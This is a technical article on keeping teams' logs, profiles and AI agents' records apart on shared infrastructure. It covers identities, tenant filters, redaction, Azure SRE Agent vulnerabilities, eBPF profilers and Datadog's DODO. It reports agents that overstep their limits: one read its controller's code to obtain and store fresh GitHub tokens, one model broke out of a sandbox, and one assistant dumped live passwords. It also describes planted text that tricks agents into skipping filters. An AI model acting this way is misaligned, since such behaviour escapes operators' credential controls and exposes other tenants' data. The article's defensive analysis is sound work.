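In November 2026, Microsoft announced that Azure SRE Agent would join Teams as a member of the customer's team, with its own identity in Entra, Microsoft's directory of accounts. Microsoft's *Agent Identity* shows that the product already used a managed identity for most of its work. This looks like the opposite of Cloudflare's decision, but Cloudflare can usually connect an agent to the employee who started it. Microsoft's *Overview of Azure SRE Agent* describes an agent that can also start work because of an alert or a schedule, and that runs background analysis when nobody is asking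 it questions. At those times there is no user whose permissions it could use.

Microsoft also offers delegated access, in which the agent uses the identity of the person running it. Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent* blog describes a second version of the agent, introduced at the same November event, that works this way. A developer opens it in the Azure Container Apps portal to debug one application. It can read only what the developer could already see, and it cannot change anything. This is the better model for shared infrastructure when a person starts the investigation.

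The blog also mentions a gap in the audit trail. When the main agent investigates resources in Amazon's cloud, Amazon's audit log records the same session name for all of that agent's investigations, so an auditor can tell which agent made a query but not who asked for it. According to Microsoft's documentation, the agent's own events include a conversation identifier, so the auditor would have to match those events with Amazon's log, probably by time.

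A product can also fail to carry out the checks its design calls for. In August 2026, Microsoft disclosed CVE-2026-62830, a missing authorization check in Azure SRE Agent that lets someone with limited access gain more. Lutra Security's *Azure SRE Agent Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026) reproduces the record, which gives the flaw a severity score of 9.9 out of 10. The score is high because an attacker could exploit the flaw over a network with few privileges and no action by another user, and could seriously affect systems beyond the agent. The record lists an official fix and no proven exploit code, but does not identify the missing check. The disclosure is a reason to keep any shared agent's own permissions small, since an attacker may gain them when a check on the user fails. It is not evidence against the new identity, because it came three months before the Entra announcement.

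The joint guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners is stricter still, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Reading raw production logs containing customers' details would not qualify under any of these arrangements, but reading error counts and durations often would.

### Runs with no user present

Token exchange doesn't work when no user is signed in. For example, if team B schedules an agent to look for slow functions at 3 a.m. every night, the agent has no user token to exchange.

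A common workaround is to store a token that belongs to one person. The instructions for connecting Azure SRE Agent to Atlassian's ticket and documentation products recommend a personal token because no one has to sign in through a browser. Microsoft notes that such a token acts with its owner's permissions and lasts until someone revokes it. If several people use the agent, they all get the owner's access to tickets and documents, and the audit records are likely to name the owner. The agent's access also changes whenever the owner moves to another team. For code on GitHub's enterprise service, Microsoft's *Bring Your Own GitHub App* offers a service identity in place of a personal token, which avoids these problems.

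When an agent runs under a service identity with no user, only its own permissions limit what it can do. They should therefore be narrower than in a session with an engineer, and the operator can create a separate identity for each scheduled job. Team B's nightly job, for example, only needs to read profiles of the four search services and send its findings to team B.

Users can also get around the intersection rule with scheduled tasks. Azure's Standard Users can create these tasks, and according to Microsoft's documentation, scheduled runs follow the same permission flow, so the agent reads with its own identity. An engineer who could not get A's logs in a chat might schedule a task that collects them overnight. To prevent this, the operator can record who created each task and check at every run that this person is still allowed to read the data. If the creator has left the company, the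 task should stop until someone else takes responsibility for it.

These limits can slow repairs during incidents. If Azure SRE Agent tries to repair a fault at night with a read-only identity, it has to ask an administrator for permission, and the fault continues until one responds. An operator may reasonably approve a few well-understood repairs in advance, but should limit that approval to particular actions on particular services.

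### Keeping other credentials out of reach

The choice of identity matters only if the agent cannot find another credential. Suppose `search-agent` cannot read A's logs, but a configuration file on its machine contains the platform team's token. The agent effectively has the platform team's permissions, and if it uses them, the log store records the access under the platform team's account.

Even without an attacker's help, an agent can replace the credential its operator chose with one it obtains itself. Microsoft describes an early test in which Azure SRE Agent was creating a pull request when its short-lived GitHub token expired. To finish the task, the agent read the source code of the program that controlled it, worked out how that program logged in to GitHub, and asked a researcher to complete a new login. It then saved the new tokens to its own files for later use.

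Running the agent in a sandbox makes this harder, but a sandbox can have flaws. The AI company Anthropic says that during external testing, its model Mythos 5.1 exploited a vulnerability in a sandbox to read files outside it. The company rated the incident as low severity.

The operator should remove every credential that the agent does not need for its task, including those in environment variables, configuration files and the home directories of people who have used the machine. The operator should also revoke any removed credential that nothing else uses.

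An agent can use credentials without holding them. Microsoft now runs the agent's tools in a sandbox and gives them placeholders instead of real credentials. When a tool sends a request, a proxy outside the sandbox checks it and replaces the placeholder with a short-lived credential. Each placeholder works once, for one operation at one destination, so an attacker who plants text that tricks the agent into revealing one gains very little. Turner reports that the UK's interim advice also suggests using such proxies.

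A proxy cannot protect a password that appears in data the agent reads. During one investigation, Azure SRE Agent found a credential in a customer's code repository and quoted it in its findings. It also saved the credential to its memory, with a note never to use it. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes secrets from tool results before they reach the model. Until an operator has a similar filter, anyone who finds a working credential in a log or repository the agent can read should replace the credential, because deleting the line would leave any copies the agent has already made.

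## Keeping teams' logs and the agent's own records apart

A log store can hide team A's payment errors from team B's engineer only if it can identify team A's lines. The agent's own records need the same protection, because the transcript of one investigation may contain lines from every source the agent read.

### How a shared store separates tenants

The most thorough method is to give each tenant a separate store, so that a badly written query in B's store can't return A's log lines. Some companies also separate the agents. According to ZenML's *Multi-Tenant AI Agent Deployment with Secure Isolation Using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), the security company Axonius gives each customer a dedicated agent and runs every session in its own small virtual machine. This suits a vendor with unrelated customers, but it is probably more than three teams in one company need.

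Tenants can also share a store that requires a tenant identifier on every request. Grafana Labs' *Security and access controls* describes this for a service that stores records of AI agents' conversations. Each request carries a header, which is a labelled line sent ahead of the content:

```
X-Scope-OrgID: team-b
```

The service files incoming data under that tenant and answers queries only from that tenant's data. By default, it rejects requests without the header.

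The header only names a tenant, so an agent that could choose its own header might write `team-a`. Grafana's user interface therefore reaches the service through a proxy. The proxy finds the signed-in user's organisation, writes the header itself, checks the user's role and forwards only certain kinds of request. An agent's log tool should go through a similar proxy, and the operator should block all other network routes to the store so that an agent with a shell can't bypass the proxy.

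A tenant identifier doesn't separate services within a team, so it can't keep B's four search services apart from its other 16. The operator needs rules on labels or rows for that. A log line might have the labels `team=b` and `service=search`, and the store adds a condition on these labels to every query. Databases offer an equivalent called row-level security. Cockroach Labs' *Multi-Tenant AI Agents* (2026) recommends enforcing such rules inside the database, where they still apply if a programmer forgets the condition in a query. Cockroach Labs sells a database with this feature, but the argument is sound.

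These rules work only if the labels are right. The collector on each machine should set them from the namespace a program runs in, since a program that sets its own labels can put the wrong team on its log lines. Shared components are harder to label. A gateway that receives requests for all three teams writes a single log, so a rule based on the service's name would show B either all of it or none. Each line in that log needs a label for the team whose service handled the request.

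### Why a trusted service has to add the tenant filter

When a model writes the query, the easiest way to apply a tenant filter is to tell the model to include one. PAR Technology, which makes software for restaurants, considered this when it built an agent that turns questions about sales into database queries. In its example, one user owns two restaurants in Chicago and another manages all 200 in the chain. If both ask for last week's total sales, the correct answer is $84,000 for the owner and $9.2 million for the manager.

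PAR Technology's *Multi-tenant LLM analytics with row-level security*, a June 2026 post on the AWS blog, explains why the company decided against relying on the model to apply the row-level filter. A model that applies the filter correctly 10,000 times in a row may leave it out the next time. If it failed about once in 10,000 queries, a platform running 50,000 queries a day would send about five of them unfiltered, even without an attack. An attacker could use planted text to make the omission much more likely.

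In PAR's production system, a request goes through these steps:

1. The application signs the request together with the identifiers of the tenant, business and user. If anyone changes an identifier on the way, the signature no longer matches and the system rejects the request.
2. A model checks whether the question is about a measure the system supports. If the question is too vague, the system asks the user to be more specific.
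3. Ordinary code writes the part of the query that selects the rows this user may see.
4. A model receives only the column names and data types of the filtered tables, and writes the analysis.
5. The system joins the two parts and runs them as one query.

For team B's agent, the same method could produce this query:

```sql
-- Written by ordinary code, from the engineer's verified identity
WITH permitted_logs AS (
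    SELECT time, service, error_code, duration_ms
    FROM all_logs
    WHERE team = 'b'
      AND service IN ('search-api', 'search-index',
                      'search-rank', 'search-suggest')
)
-- Written by the model
SELECT service, COUNT(*) AS errors
FROM permitted_logs
WHERE error_code IS NOT NULL
GROUP BY service;
```

Here `permitted_logs` is a temporary table that exists only while the query runs. It contains none of team A's errors, so the model can't find them there even if someone persuades it to look.

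PAR also argues, less convincingly, that even a fully manipulated model can't use tables whose names it has never seen. The full table, `all_logs`, is still in the database, and the model's half of the query runs under the same account as the filter, which needs read access to the full table. A model that guessed the name could write `FROM all_logs` and avoid the filter. A coding agent might not have to guess, because it may be able to read the repository that contains the filter's code.

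PAR does not describe a check on which tables the model's half of the query names. An operator who copies the design should add one that allows only permitted tables. Row-level security on `all_logs`, tied to the engineer's identity, would give some protection if that check failed.

The model should not pass the tenant identifier between services either. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Implementing tenant isolation using Agents for Amazon Bedrock in a multi-tenant environment* warns against relying on a language model to pass security information accurately. A log tool can let the model choose a time range and a search term, but it should have no parameter for the team. The proxy can get the team from the engineer's session.

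### Investigating faults that cross teams

If team A's payment service is slowing down team B's searches, an agent that can read only B's logs will see search requests waiting for a reply but not the reason.

The filter can also mislead the agent. If it withholds A's errors, the agent gets the same empty list that a healthy service would return, and may report that payments had no errors. The log tool should therefore indicate when results have been withheld, unless the existence of the other service is confidential.

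Often B needs only a finding from A, which a diagnostic script like those on Meta's DrP platform can provide. When B needs the records themselves, A can approve a grant that expires:

1. B's engineer requests the payment service's errors between 13:00 and 14:00 and gives the incident number.
2. An engineer on team A approves access to the time, error code and duration of each error, but not to the message text.
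3. The proxy widens the tenant filter to include those fields for this one session.
4. After two hours, the proxy narrows the filter again without anyone having to remember to do it.

Such a grant can be small. Among the Microsoft services that Ghosh and colleagues mapped, access to everything an average service directly depends on would cover only about 1.5% of the services. The main drawback is the delay if the fault happens at night and nobody on team A is awake to approve access. Team A could reduce this delay by approving access to harmless data, such as error counts, in advance.

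After a grant expires, the agent can't run new queries, but anything it has already read remains in its transcript. When Team A approves the grant, it should therefore decide who may read the transcript and when the operator must delete it.

### Removing passwords and personal data

A tenant filter doesn't help if B's own logs contain data that B's engineers shouldn't see, such as customers' passwords. Such data usually gets there by accident. A program may log a whole web request, including the token that identifies the user. When a database connection fails, the error message may include the password. A customer may type a password into the user name box, and the service then logs it as an unknown user name. Web addresses, which traces often record, can contain email addresses or codes for resetting a password.

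Agents can also bring secrets into their own records. Udinmwen (2026), in *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak*, describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, then collected all the variables set on the computer and leaked live passwords. The assistant admitted exposing production passwords and tokens for a human resources system after repeatedly reading entire configuration files over ten sessions. A tool that returns one named setting would be safer than one that prints the whole file.

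The usual defence is to search text for patterns and mask whatever matches. For example, one type of Amazon access key consists of `AKIA` followed by 16 capital letters or digits, which a filter can find with the expression `AKIA[0-9A-Z]{16}`. With another pattern for email addresses, it might change a log line like this:

```
Before: login failed user=ana@example.com key=AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE note="tried tulip-42"
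After:  login failed user=[EMAIL] key=[ACCESS KEY] note="tried tulip-42"
```

The password `tulip-42` gets through because nothing about its form identifies it as a password. The filter would probably also miss a customer's name, a key split over two lines, or a token in the company's own format. It can't search images unless other software first extracts the text, and coding agents also save screenshots of their work. *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* (Corvin, 2026) reports that agents left more than 13,000 images in public repositories, exposing customer records and unreleased features.

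A filter may also cover only some of the copies. Warp, a development environment in which agents write and test code, has an optional filter that masks secrets before text goes to its model providers. Warp's *Security overview* says that telemetry goes through a separate mechanism. The researcher hkalice found authentication tokens and permanent account identifiers in the network log of a March 2026 version of Warp. Grafana Labs' *Privacy and access* advises customers to review the coverage and limits of redaction before they send any agent data. Customers can test the coverage by planting a fake secret of each type and searching every store for it, as with the markers for testing permissions.

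Choosing which fields a program may log is safer than trying to recognise every secret afterwards. If an agent has to know whether errors affect one customer or many, the program can replace each email address with a keyed hash, a code computed from the address and a secret key. The same address always produces the same code, so the agent can count customers without seeing who they are. The secret key prevents others from computing the codes for likely addresses and looking for matches.

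If possible, the program should remove secrets before it writes the log line. A filter in the log store leaves the secrets in the files on each machine, and a filter in the agent's tool leaves them in both the files and the store.

### The agent's transcripts, memory and caches

An agent that obeys every tenant filter can still combine several teams' data in its own records. Its transcript usually holds the engineer's question, the tool results and the answer. When the text gets too long for the model, the surrounding software often replaces older parts with a summary. Many agents also save findings to memory that persists between sessions.

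Summaries and memories can omit where a fact came from. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which memory systems merged entries. In 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, the merged entry kept a claim but dropped restrictions on how the agent could use it. Unauthorized actions resulted, and storing a label with each entry eliminated them.

Suppose the agent uses its two-hour grant to investigate team A's payment errors and saves a note that payments through one bank fail every afternoon. A week later, an engineer on team C asks about payments, and the agent answers from the note. The log store never receives a query, so its tenant filter has no effect. To prevent this, each note needs a label for every tenant whose data went into it, and a trusted service needs to check the labels before the model sees the note. If a note combines data from teams A and B, only someone allowed to read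 both teams' data should get it.

Labelling only some of the memories is unlikely to be enough. In another experiment that Shah and Kathrotia cite, a shared memory tracked which sources each piece of data came from and used those records to block leaks. It stopped all the measured leakage only after it had recorded 75–90% of the links between data and sources.

Caches, which store results for reuse, can leak data in a simpler way. If PAR's agent looked up old answers only by the wording of the question, the owner of two restaurants could receive the $9.2 million figure for the whole chain. The cache has to look up answers by the user's permissions as well as the question. PAR gives each session a key made from the tenant, business and user identifiers, and a cache could use the same key.

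The server that runs the model may also keep a cache of intermediate calculations for text it has already processed. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit of seven families of openly available models, in which the server kept calculations from an abandoned part of a session. These changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the abandoned text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. The audit did not test for leaks between tenants, but its results are a reason to start a new session with a new cache when an agent moves from one tenant's work to another's.

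Companies also collect transcripts deliberately to supervise their agents. The Hacker News' *Securing Claude Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Compliance API now provides session transcripts from its coding agent, Claude Code, but does not cover local configurations or the activity of other companies' models. Anyone who gathers these transcripts in one place should restrict access to them at least as tightly as access to the logs quoted in them.

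### CVE-2026-32173: outsiders could watch Azure SRE Agent

Azure SRE Agent sent all its activity over a live connection. The service checked that anyone connecting had a valid token, but not that they belonged to the organisation whose agent it was.

Yanir Tsarimi, a researcher at the security company Enclave, found that an outsider could exploit this as follows:

1. The attacker opens a free Azure account and obtains a valid token.
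2. The attacker works out the web address of another organisation's agent, which was predictable.
3. The attacker connects to the agent's live stream with the token.
4. The service accepts the connection and sends the attacker the agent's activity as it happens.

According to PointGuard AI's *A Token Gap Let Outsiders Eavesdrop on Azure’s SRE Agent (CVE-2026-32173)*, Tsarimi needed about 15 lines of Python and saw live deployment credentials in the stream. Tsarimi, quoted by longform.social, said a stranger from an unrelated company could silently listen to every conversation the agent had. The agent had already read the data with its own permissions, so an attacker did not have to mislead the model or get past a log store's tenant filter.

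Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), published on 2 April, gives the flaw a severity score of 8.6 out of 10. The score reflects a serious loss of confidentiality, but no ability to change data or interrupt the service. Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers. It said that customers did not need to do anything and that it knew of no attacks using the flaw.

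The fix did not protect credentials that someone had already seen, so a cautious customer who used the agent before April might still replace any that appeared in its sessions. The customer or Microsoft would need a record of connections to find out whether anyone had listened in. securityv0 (2026) recommends recording which tenant connected to which agent session, when and for how long. A log of only the customer's own users would not show a listener from another organisation.

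The missing check would have compared the organisation named in the token with the one that owned the agent. That would keep out users from other organisations, but it wouldn't separate teams within a company. Microsoft uses "tenant" for a whole customer organisation, so teams A, B and C would normally belong to the same tenant. If they share an agent, the live stream also needs a check that each viewer may see that particular session.

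### The Azure Data Explorer leak

Permission checks can also work exactly as designed while the results end up in someone else's log. This happened in Azure Data Explorer, a Microsoft service that companies use to store and query large amounts of data, including telemetry. Tenable's *Microsoft Azure Data Explorer Cross-Tenant Data Leak with Custom Dashboard* describes the attack:

1. The attacker created a dashboard in their own organisation, with queries that read from the victim's database.
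2. The attacker shared the dashboard with a victim who had access to that database.
3. When the victim opened the dashboard, the queries ran with the victim's credentials.
4. Each query took one character of the victim's data and compared it with every possible character. On a match, the query failed with an error message that gave the character and its position.
5. The error messages appeared in the attacker's query log, where the attacker put the characters back together.

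The attacker had to know the names of the victim's database and table, and the victim had to accept the invitation. Tenable reported the flaw on 4 December 2025. Microsoft rated it critical and had fixed it by 27 January 2026.

The dashboard made the victim's browser session a confused deputy. An agent that opens dashboards with an engineer's permissions could cause a similar leak, for example by following a link in an alert. A dashboard's queries should therefore run only on data that its author may also read. Operators should treat error messages as sensitive, since they can contain the data that caused the error, and store them under the tenant that owns that data.

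### The Warp breach

The October 2026 breach at Warp exposed agents' records through a vendor. Warp's chief executive, Zach Lloyd, said the company had discovered "active and narrow-banded exploitation of a vendor in Warp's infrastructure". It detected the attack within hours and limited its effects. Lloyd estimated that roughly 1% of users may have been affected, according to Bot Mutiny's *Warp Breach Exposes AI Agent Logs, Telemetry* (2026). Warp claims at least 800,000 users, so this would be about 8,000 people.

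The attackers reached agents' decision logs and users' telemetry. Warp has not disclosed whether these contained source code, prompts or credentials, and it has not named the vendor. Early findings suggest that the attackers used a coordinated group of AI agents. Antipov notes in *Взлом подрядчика — и журналы ИИ-агентов Warp под угрозой* (2026) that Lloyd has not yet published technical evidence for this. Warp notified the users it identified as affected, informed the police and brought in the security company CrowdStrike.

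The week before, a breach at OpenCode, another AI coding platform, exposed stored keys for outside model providers, and some users faced unauthorized charges of up to $1,700. Investigators have not established a connection between the two attacks.

Warp's documentation shows how hard it can be for a customer to know what a supplier holds. Warp has agreements under which model providers do not retain customers' requests, but these don't cover what Warp itself stores. Users can turn telemetry off, but when it is on, Warp keeps the data indefinitely for analytics and debugging. Transcripts of agents' work can contain code and are stored separately, so turning off telemetry does not delete them.

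Keeping records for less time would limit the damage from such a breach. If a company's agents run 50 sessions a day, it would hold transcripts of 36,500 sessions after two years, or 1,500 if it deleted them after 30 days. Before sending transcripts to a supplier, an operator should find out which other companies will receive them and how long each will keep them.

### What an audit record should hold

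Deleting transcripts early makes it harder to investigate an incident that comes to light months later. Shah and Kathrotia offer a way around this: keep a short record of each step, and put the full text in a separate store with stricter access or encryption. For the query that B's agent makes under A's grant, the record might contain the following:

```
{
  "time": "2026-12-04T14:35:11Z",
  "session": "s-4821",
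  "user": "engineer-b",
  "user_tenant": "team-b",
  "agent": "search-agent",
  "action": "logs.read",
  "data_tenant": "team-a",
  "source": "payment-service",
  "fields": ["time", "error_code", "duration_ms"],
  "rows": 212,
  "grant": "g-77",
  "grant_uses": 1,
  "result_hash": "9f2c...",
  "full_text": "restricted/s-4821/12",
  "previous_record": "41be..."
}
```

From this record, an investigator can see who asked, which agent made the query, whose data it read and which grant allowed it, but not the contents of any log line. Team A could have access to every record that names it in `data_tenant`, to see who has been reading its logs.

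The `result_hash` field is a keyed hash of the rows the agent received. If the agent later quotes an error that the investigator can't find in the log store, the investigator can use the hash to check whether the saved copy is the one the agent read. Search terms need hashing too. If an engineer asks the agent to find every error for `ana@example.com`, a record of the full query would contain the customer's address. The software can record the form of the query, with a keyed hash in place of the address.

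The `previous_record` field contains a hash of the record before it. If someone changes or deletes a record, the hash in the next one no longer matches the record before it. The mismatch reveals tampering but doesn't prevent it, and a person who can rewrite the whole store can also recalculate the hashes. Shah and Kathrotia exclude that case from their design. An operator can guard against it by regularly copying the latest hash to a system that the store's administrators don't control.

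The software around the model should write the agent's records, because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. The agent must not be able to change these records. Even then, an agent that finds an unlogged route to some data will leave no record of using it, and an attacker may be able to flood the log with events.

Many existing logs lack basic information. In one study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, researchers replayed recorded agent sessions and found that the logs rarely included approvals and never included times. Shah and Kathrotia tested their own design on 240 sessions with deliberately introduced faults. The design caught violations that went undetected with logs of tool calls alone, and its simple checks took microseconds.

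The full text can expire sooner than the short record unless the agent saved something from the session to its memory. In that case, Shah and Kathrotia advise keeping the relevant part of the transcript for as long as the memory exists, so that an investigator can trace where the memory came from. An operator who wants to delete transcripts after 30 days therefore has to delete the memories based on them too, or keep part of the sensitive text.

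## Limiting what a profiler collects on shared machines

A profiler on a shared machine observes every team's programs at once, unlike a log store, which can sort lines by team as they arrive because each line comes from one program. The profiler can collect anything from function names to the contents of a customer's request, so the operator has to decide what it collects as well as who may read the data afterwards.

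### How a continuous profiler works

A continuous profiler runs in production all the time. Grafana Labs' *Continuous profiling in production* (2026) describes the usual cycle:

1. A timer fires 100 times a second.
2. Each time, the profiler records the call stack, which is the chain of functions active at that moment.
3. It adds up identical stacks and keeps the counts in memory.
4. Every 15 seconds, it sends the counts to a central store.

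Suppose team B's search service keeps one processor core busy for 15 seconds. The 1,500 samples might add up like this:

```
samples   active functions
    300   handle_search > rank_results > sort_scores
    450   handle_search > rank_results > load_weights
    750   handle_search > read_index
```

`sort_scores` accounts for 300 of the 1,500 samples, or 20% of the processor time. `rank_results` accounts for 50%, including the functions it calls. These are estimates, and if the samples are independent, the standard error for a function with share $p$ in $n$ samples is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For `sort_scores` that is about 1 percentage point, and an hour of samples would reduce it to less than 0.1.

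Grafana Labs says profiling uses a low single-digit percentage of processor time and usually less than 50 MB of memory for each running copy of a service. This overhead is low enough for a company to leave profiling on everywhere, so profiles of every tenant may exist before anyone connects an agent.

### How eBPF lets one collector observe every program

Some profilers run inside the program they measure and collect data only from that program. Others use eBPF, a Linux facility that runs small programs inside the kernel. These profilers load an eBPF program and attach it to an event, such as a timer or a request to open a file. The kernel runs the eBPF program whenever that event occurs, whichever process caused it.

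The collector in Grafana Labs' *OpenTelemetry eBPF profiler* takes 97 samples a second from every process on a machine. One copy runs on each machine, in a privileged container that can see all the machine's processes.

Containers share the machine's kernel, but each normally has its own view of the running processes and files. *Cross Container Attacks* (He, Guo et al., 2023) showed that eBPF tracing programs are not restricted by these separate views. A tracing program loaded from one container can observe processes in the others and read their memory. eBPF networking programs are more confined, because they can attach only to their own container's network interfaces.

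Before running an eBPF program, the kernel checks only that the program will finish and won't corrupt the kernel, so a program that copies another tenant's password can pass. Linux permissions don't prevent this either. *KrakenGuard* (Patel, Buhl-Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a process with the permissions for eBPF and performance monitoring can load any tracing program, and that Linux cannot confine it to one namespace.

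### Attacks from one container on another

He et al. tested 11 online services where people write and run code. Five allowed eBPF tracing, and the researchers broke out of the containers on all five. On two of these, users shared a kernel, so an attacker could have stolen other users' data.

The researchers also searched Docker Hub, a public library of container images, for containers with the necessary permissions. About 2.6% of its 343,068 active repositories had instructions that would grant them. Banning the dangerous features would be difficult because monitoring products need them too. The researchers examined eight popular eBPF tools, and all five that used tracing relied on a function that reads other processes' memory.

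The problem persists on newer systems. Deshpande and Bera (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis of eBPF-enabled Containerized Deployments of 5G Core Networks*, used Linux 6.14 with its default security settings. They assumed that an attacker controlled one container with broad permissions, which the container needed to forward network traffic. From that container, they listed processes in other containers, captured a private login key as another container used it, and shut down a security monitor.

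In all these attacks, the attacker started with a container that could use eBPF, which most containers cannot do. Whoever controls the profiler's container can therefore probably read other tenants' memory, even if the profiler itself collects only function names. The attacks don't show that a tenant without eBPF access could do the same.

### What each kind of collection reveals

Suppose a profiler and a debugging tool observe team A's payment service while it handles one request. Depending on the settings, they could collect any of the following:

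```
Names and timings    pay > check_fraud > load_history    4.1% of processor time
Labels               endpoint=/pay  customer=northgate-clinic  request=7f31
Captured arguments   check_fraud(name="Ana Ruiz", card="4000...", amount=310)
Memory dump          all of the program's memory, including other requests
                     in progress and the database password
```

Function names and timings are the least sensitive data a profiler collects, but they can still reveal business information. Names often include the package a function comes from, so they show which products a team uses and may hint at an unannounced feature. Changes in timing can show when a service is busy.

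Labels are descriptive fields attached to a profile. Some are harmless, such as the software version, but others name a customer or identify a request. A request identifier can also link a profile to the matching logs and traces, which may contain much more. Loibl's *Iteratively explore your flame graphs with the MCP sandwich tool* describes a Polar Signals tool that lets agents list the values of a label. If a company labelled its profiles by customer, an agent could use this tool to list the customers without opening a profile.

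An ordinary sampling profiler doesn't capture arguments, the values that a program passes to a function. A tool such as Datadog's Live Debugger does, using logpoints, which record values at a chosen line of code without stopping the program. *Live Debugger* limits a logpoint that captures variables to one capture a second, which still allows up to 3,600 sets of values an hour. In a payment service, many of these would contain personal data.

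A memory dump is a copy of a program's memory at one moment. It is easily confused with a memory profile, which shows only which functions requested memory and how much. A dump can contain passwords, encryption keys and many customers' requests, and a filter that matches patterns is unlikely to find them all. An agent looking for slow code shouldn't need a dump. If diagnosing a crash requires one, an engineer on the team that owns the service should examine it and give the agent only the relevant finding.

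### Strobelight at Meta

Strobelight runs profilers on all of Meta's production machines, so it is a likely source of the profiles that the company's Capacity Efficiency agents query. Meta counted 42 profilers in it, many of them built with eBPF. A handful run automatically on every machine, at intervals that Strobelight adjusts each day. For example, if a team wants 40,000 samples an hour from a service on 1,000 machines, Strobelight starts at a conservative rate, counts the samples it collected and changes the rate the next day.

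When two services share a machine, Strobelight by default profiles both with whichever team's settings yield more samples. One team's choice can therefore increase how much data Strobelight collects about the other team's service.

Strobelight also attaches extra data to call stacks, including request identifiers. If the built-in profilers aren't enough, an engineer can write a short eBPF script and have Strobelight run it on any number of machines within hours. Meta acknowledges that this sounds "powerfully dangerous". The safeguards it describes prevent scripts from slowing services down, overloading the databases or interfering with other profilers, but they don't limit whose data a script may read.

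Collecting this widely helps engineers find waste. An engineer searching Strobelight's data found that one of Meta's largest advertising services was copying a list unnecessarily. Meta estimates that the one-character fix saved the equivalent of 15,000 servers a year. Efficiency specialists also use the data to find shared libraries that waste processor time across many services, which would be hard to do from one team's profiles.

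Other companies are building similar systems. InfoQ's *Pinterest and Intel Take Open-Source Profiling to Internet Scale* (2026) reports that Pinterest has worked with Intel to extend an open-source profiler across its fleet.

### Datadog's DODO

A profile shows where a program spends its time but not what data it was processing. DODO, Datadog's system for optimising code with agents, uses both kinds of information. Ahmed and Bejda explain in *Why AI code optimization needs production-grounded benchmarks* that an agent needs a benchmark, a repeatable speed test, to tell whether a change helps. If the benchmark's data doesn't resemble production data, the agent may speed up code for cases that rarely occur.

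DODO therefore uses one agent to build a realistic benchmark and a second to optimise the code. The first agent receives a production profile of the chosen function and everything it calls, without branches that account for less than 1% of the time. It also places Live Debugger probes that capture real calls, including the function's arguments and the internal state of the object it belongs to. It then works in a loop:

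1. It writes a benchmark in the programming language Go, using the captured calls as test cases.
2. A tool runs the benchmark three times and compares its profile with the one from production.
3. The tool returns a similarity score and the largest differences. For example, a function might take 12% of the time in production but only 2% in the benchmark.
4. The agent adjusts the benchmark, in this case by adding inputs that use that function more.
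5. The loop ends when the similarity reaches 98% or the agent runs out of turns.

The benchmark has to run on the same type of processor as the production service, because the same operation can take a different amount of time on another type.

The second agent can change the service's code but not the benchmark, so it can't improve its score by making the benchmark easier. It reads the code, makes a change, runs the service's tests and then the benchmark, and repeats. DODO saves every version and selects the fastest, in case a later edit makes the code slower.

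Datadog tried this on eight functions in a large service that its engineers had already spent years optimising. Much of the service's work involves tags, short labels such as a host name or version number. The last column below shows each function's share of processor time multiplied by the reduction that DODO found.

| Function | Share of service's processor time | Reduction within the function | Main change | Implied saving for the service |
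|---|---|---|---|---|
| `intern` | 9.8% | 40% | Store tag identifiers for each host | 3.9% |
| `MergeTags` | 11.5% | 4% | Sort two halves separately, then merge | 0.5% |
| `NormalizeTags` | 7.5% | 22% | Convert ordinary capital letters faster | 1.7% |
| `HandleFromSortedTags` | 3.7% | 15% | Write results directly to their destination | 0.6% |
| `ComputeTagsHash` | 3.2% | 27% | Use cheaper temporary memory | 0.9% |
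| `FilterPayloads` | 2.7% | 75% | Look up exact matches directly | 2.0% |
| `writeTagsetsMut` | 2.0% | 76% | Replace a general sort with one for small numbers | 1.5% |
| `filterTags` | 1.1% | 82% | Reject unwanted tags earlier | 0.9% |

Datadog has deployed three of the optimisations, which cut the service's total processor use by more than 8% and freed on the order of 10,000 processor cores. This is strong evidence that the benchmark gains carry over to production. The three largest savings in the table add up to about 7.6%, so at least one change may have saved slightly more in production than on the benchmark. Ahmed and Bejda estimate that similar work by hand would have taken their team weeks or longer.

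### Why captured values helped, and what they put at risk

The captured arguments were most useful for `NormalizeTags`, which converts tags to a standard form. About 25% of the captured tags contained capital letters, often in timestamps or version names. The benchmark kept that proportion, and the second agent found a shortcut that helps only when capitals are about that common. The profile alone would have shown that the conversion was slow, but not how often tags contained capital letters.

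For `FilterPayloads`, the internal state mattered more. The function checks data against a long list of rules, some for exact matches and others for patterns, and the benchmark spent 86.5% of its time going through this list. The first agent had captured the actual rules, so it didn't have to reconstruct them from complicated setup code. The second agent then made the exact matches much faster to find.

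Ahmed and Bejda argue that an artificial benchmark would have missed the `NormalizeTags` improvement. That is plausible, but they report no comparison run without captured calls, so we can't tell how much of the 8% depended on those calls.

Captured values are risky because they can contain sensitive details. In a payment service, the arguments might be card numbers, and the internal state might include a password or one customer's fraud rules. A benchmark built from captured calls can spread these values further. If someone saves it in the code repository, everyone who can read the code can read the values, and they may stay there long after the debugging tool has deleted its copy. Before anyone saves a benchmark, a script should replace real values with invented ones that have the same relevant properties, such as length and proportion of capital letters.

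Datadog avoided much of this risk by capturing calls only from internal instances of the service, which had realistic data patterns but were "disconnected from any customer data". It collected the profile, which is less sensitive, from all production instances. This works because the captured calls only have to include each kind of input that affects speed. The first agent can then adjust how often each kind occurs until the benchmark matches the production profile.

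A company without a realistic internal instance would have to create one, perhaps by having staff use a test copy of the service. That instance would still not receive inputs that only real customers send. The similarity score would show the gap if those inputs had a large effect on the profile, but it could miss rare ones.

### Filtering by tenant at collection

For the three-team platform, the first decision is whether team B's agent needs an eBPF collector at all. Go and Java have profilers that run inside or alongside a single program. Using one of these for the four search services would take team B some work, but it would collect nothing from teams A and C. This is probably the best choice for an agent with such a narrow job.

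If the platform already has a machine-wide collector, the collector should label each sample with the team that owns the program, then drop other teams' samples before sending team B's profiles to the store. Dropping those samples doesn't make team B's figures less accurate, because the share of time that its search program spends in each function depends only on samples from that program.

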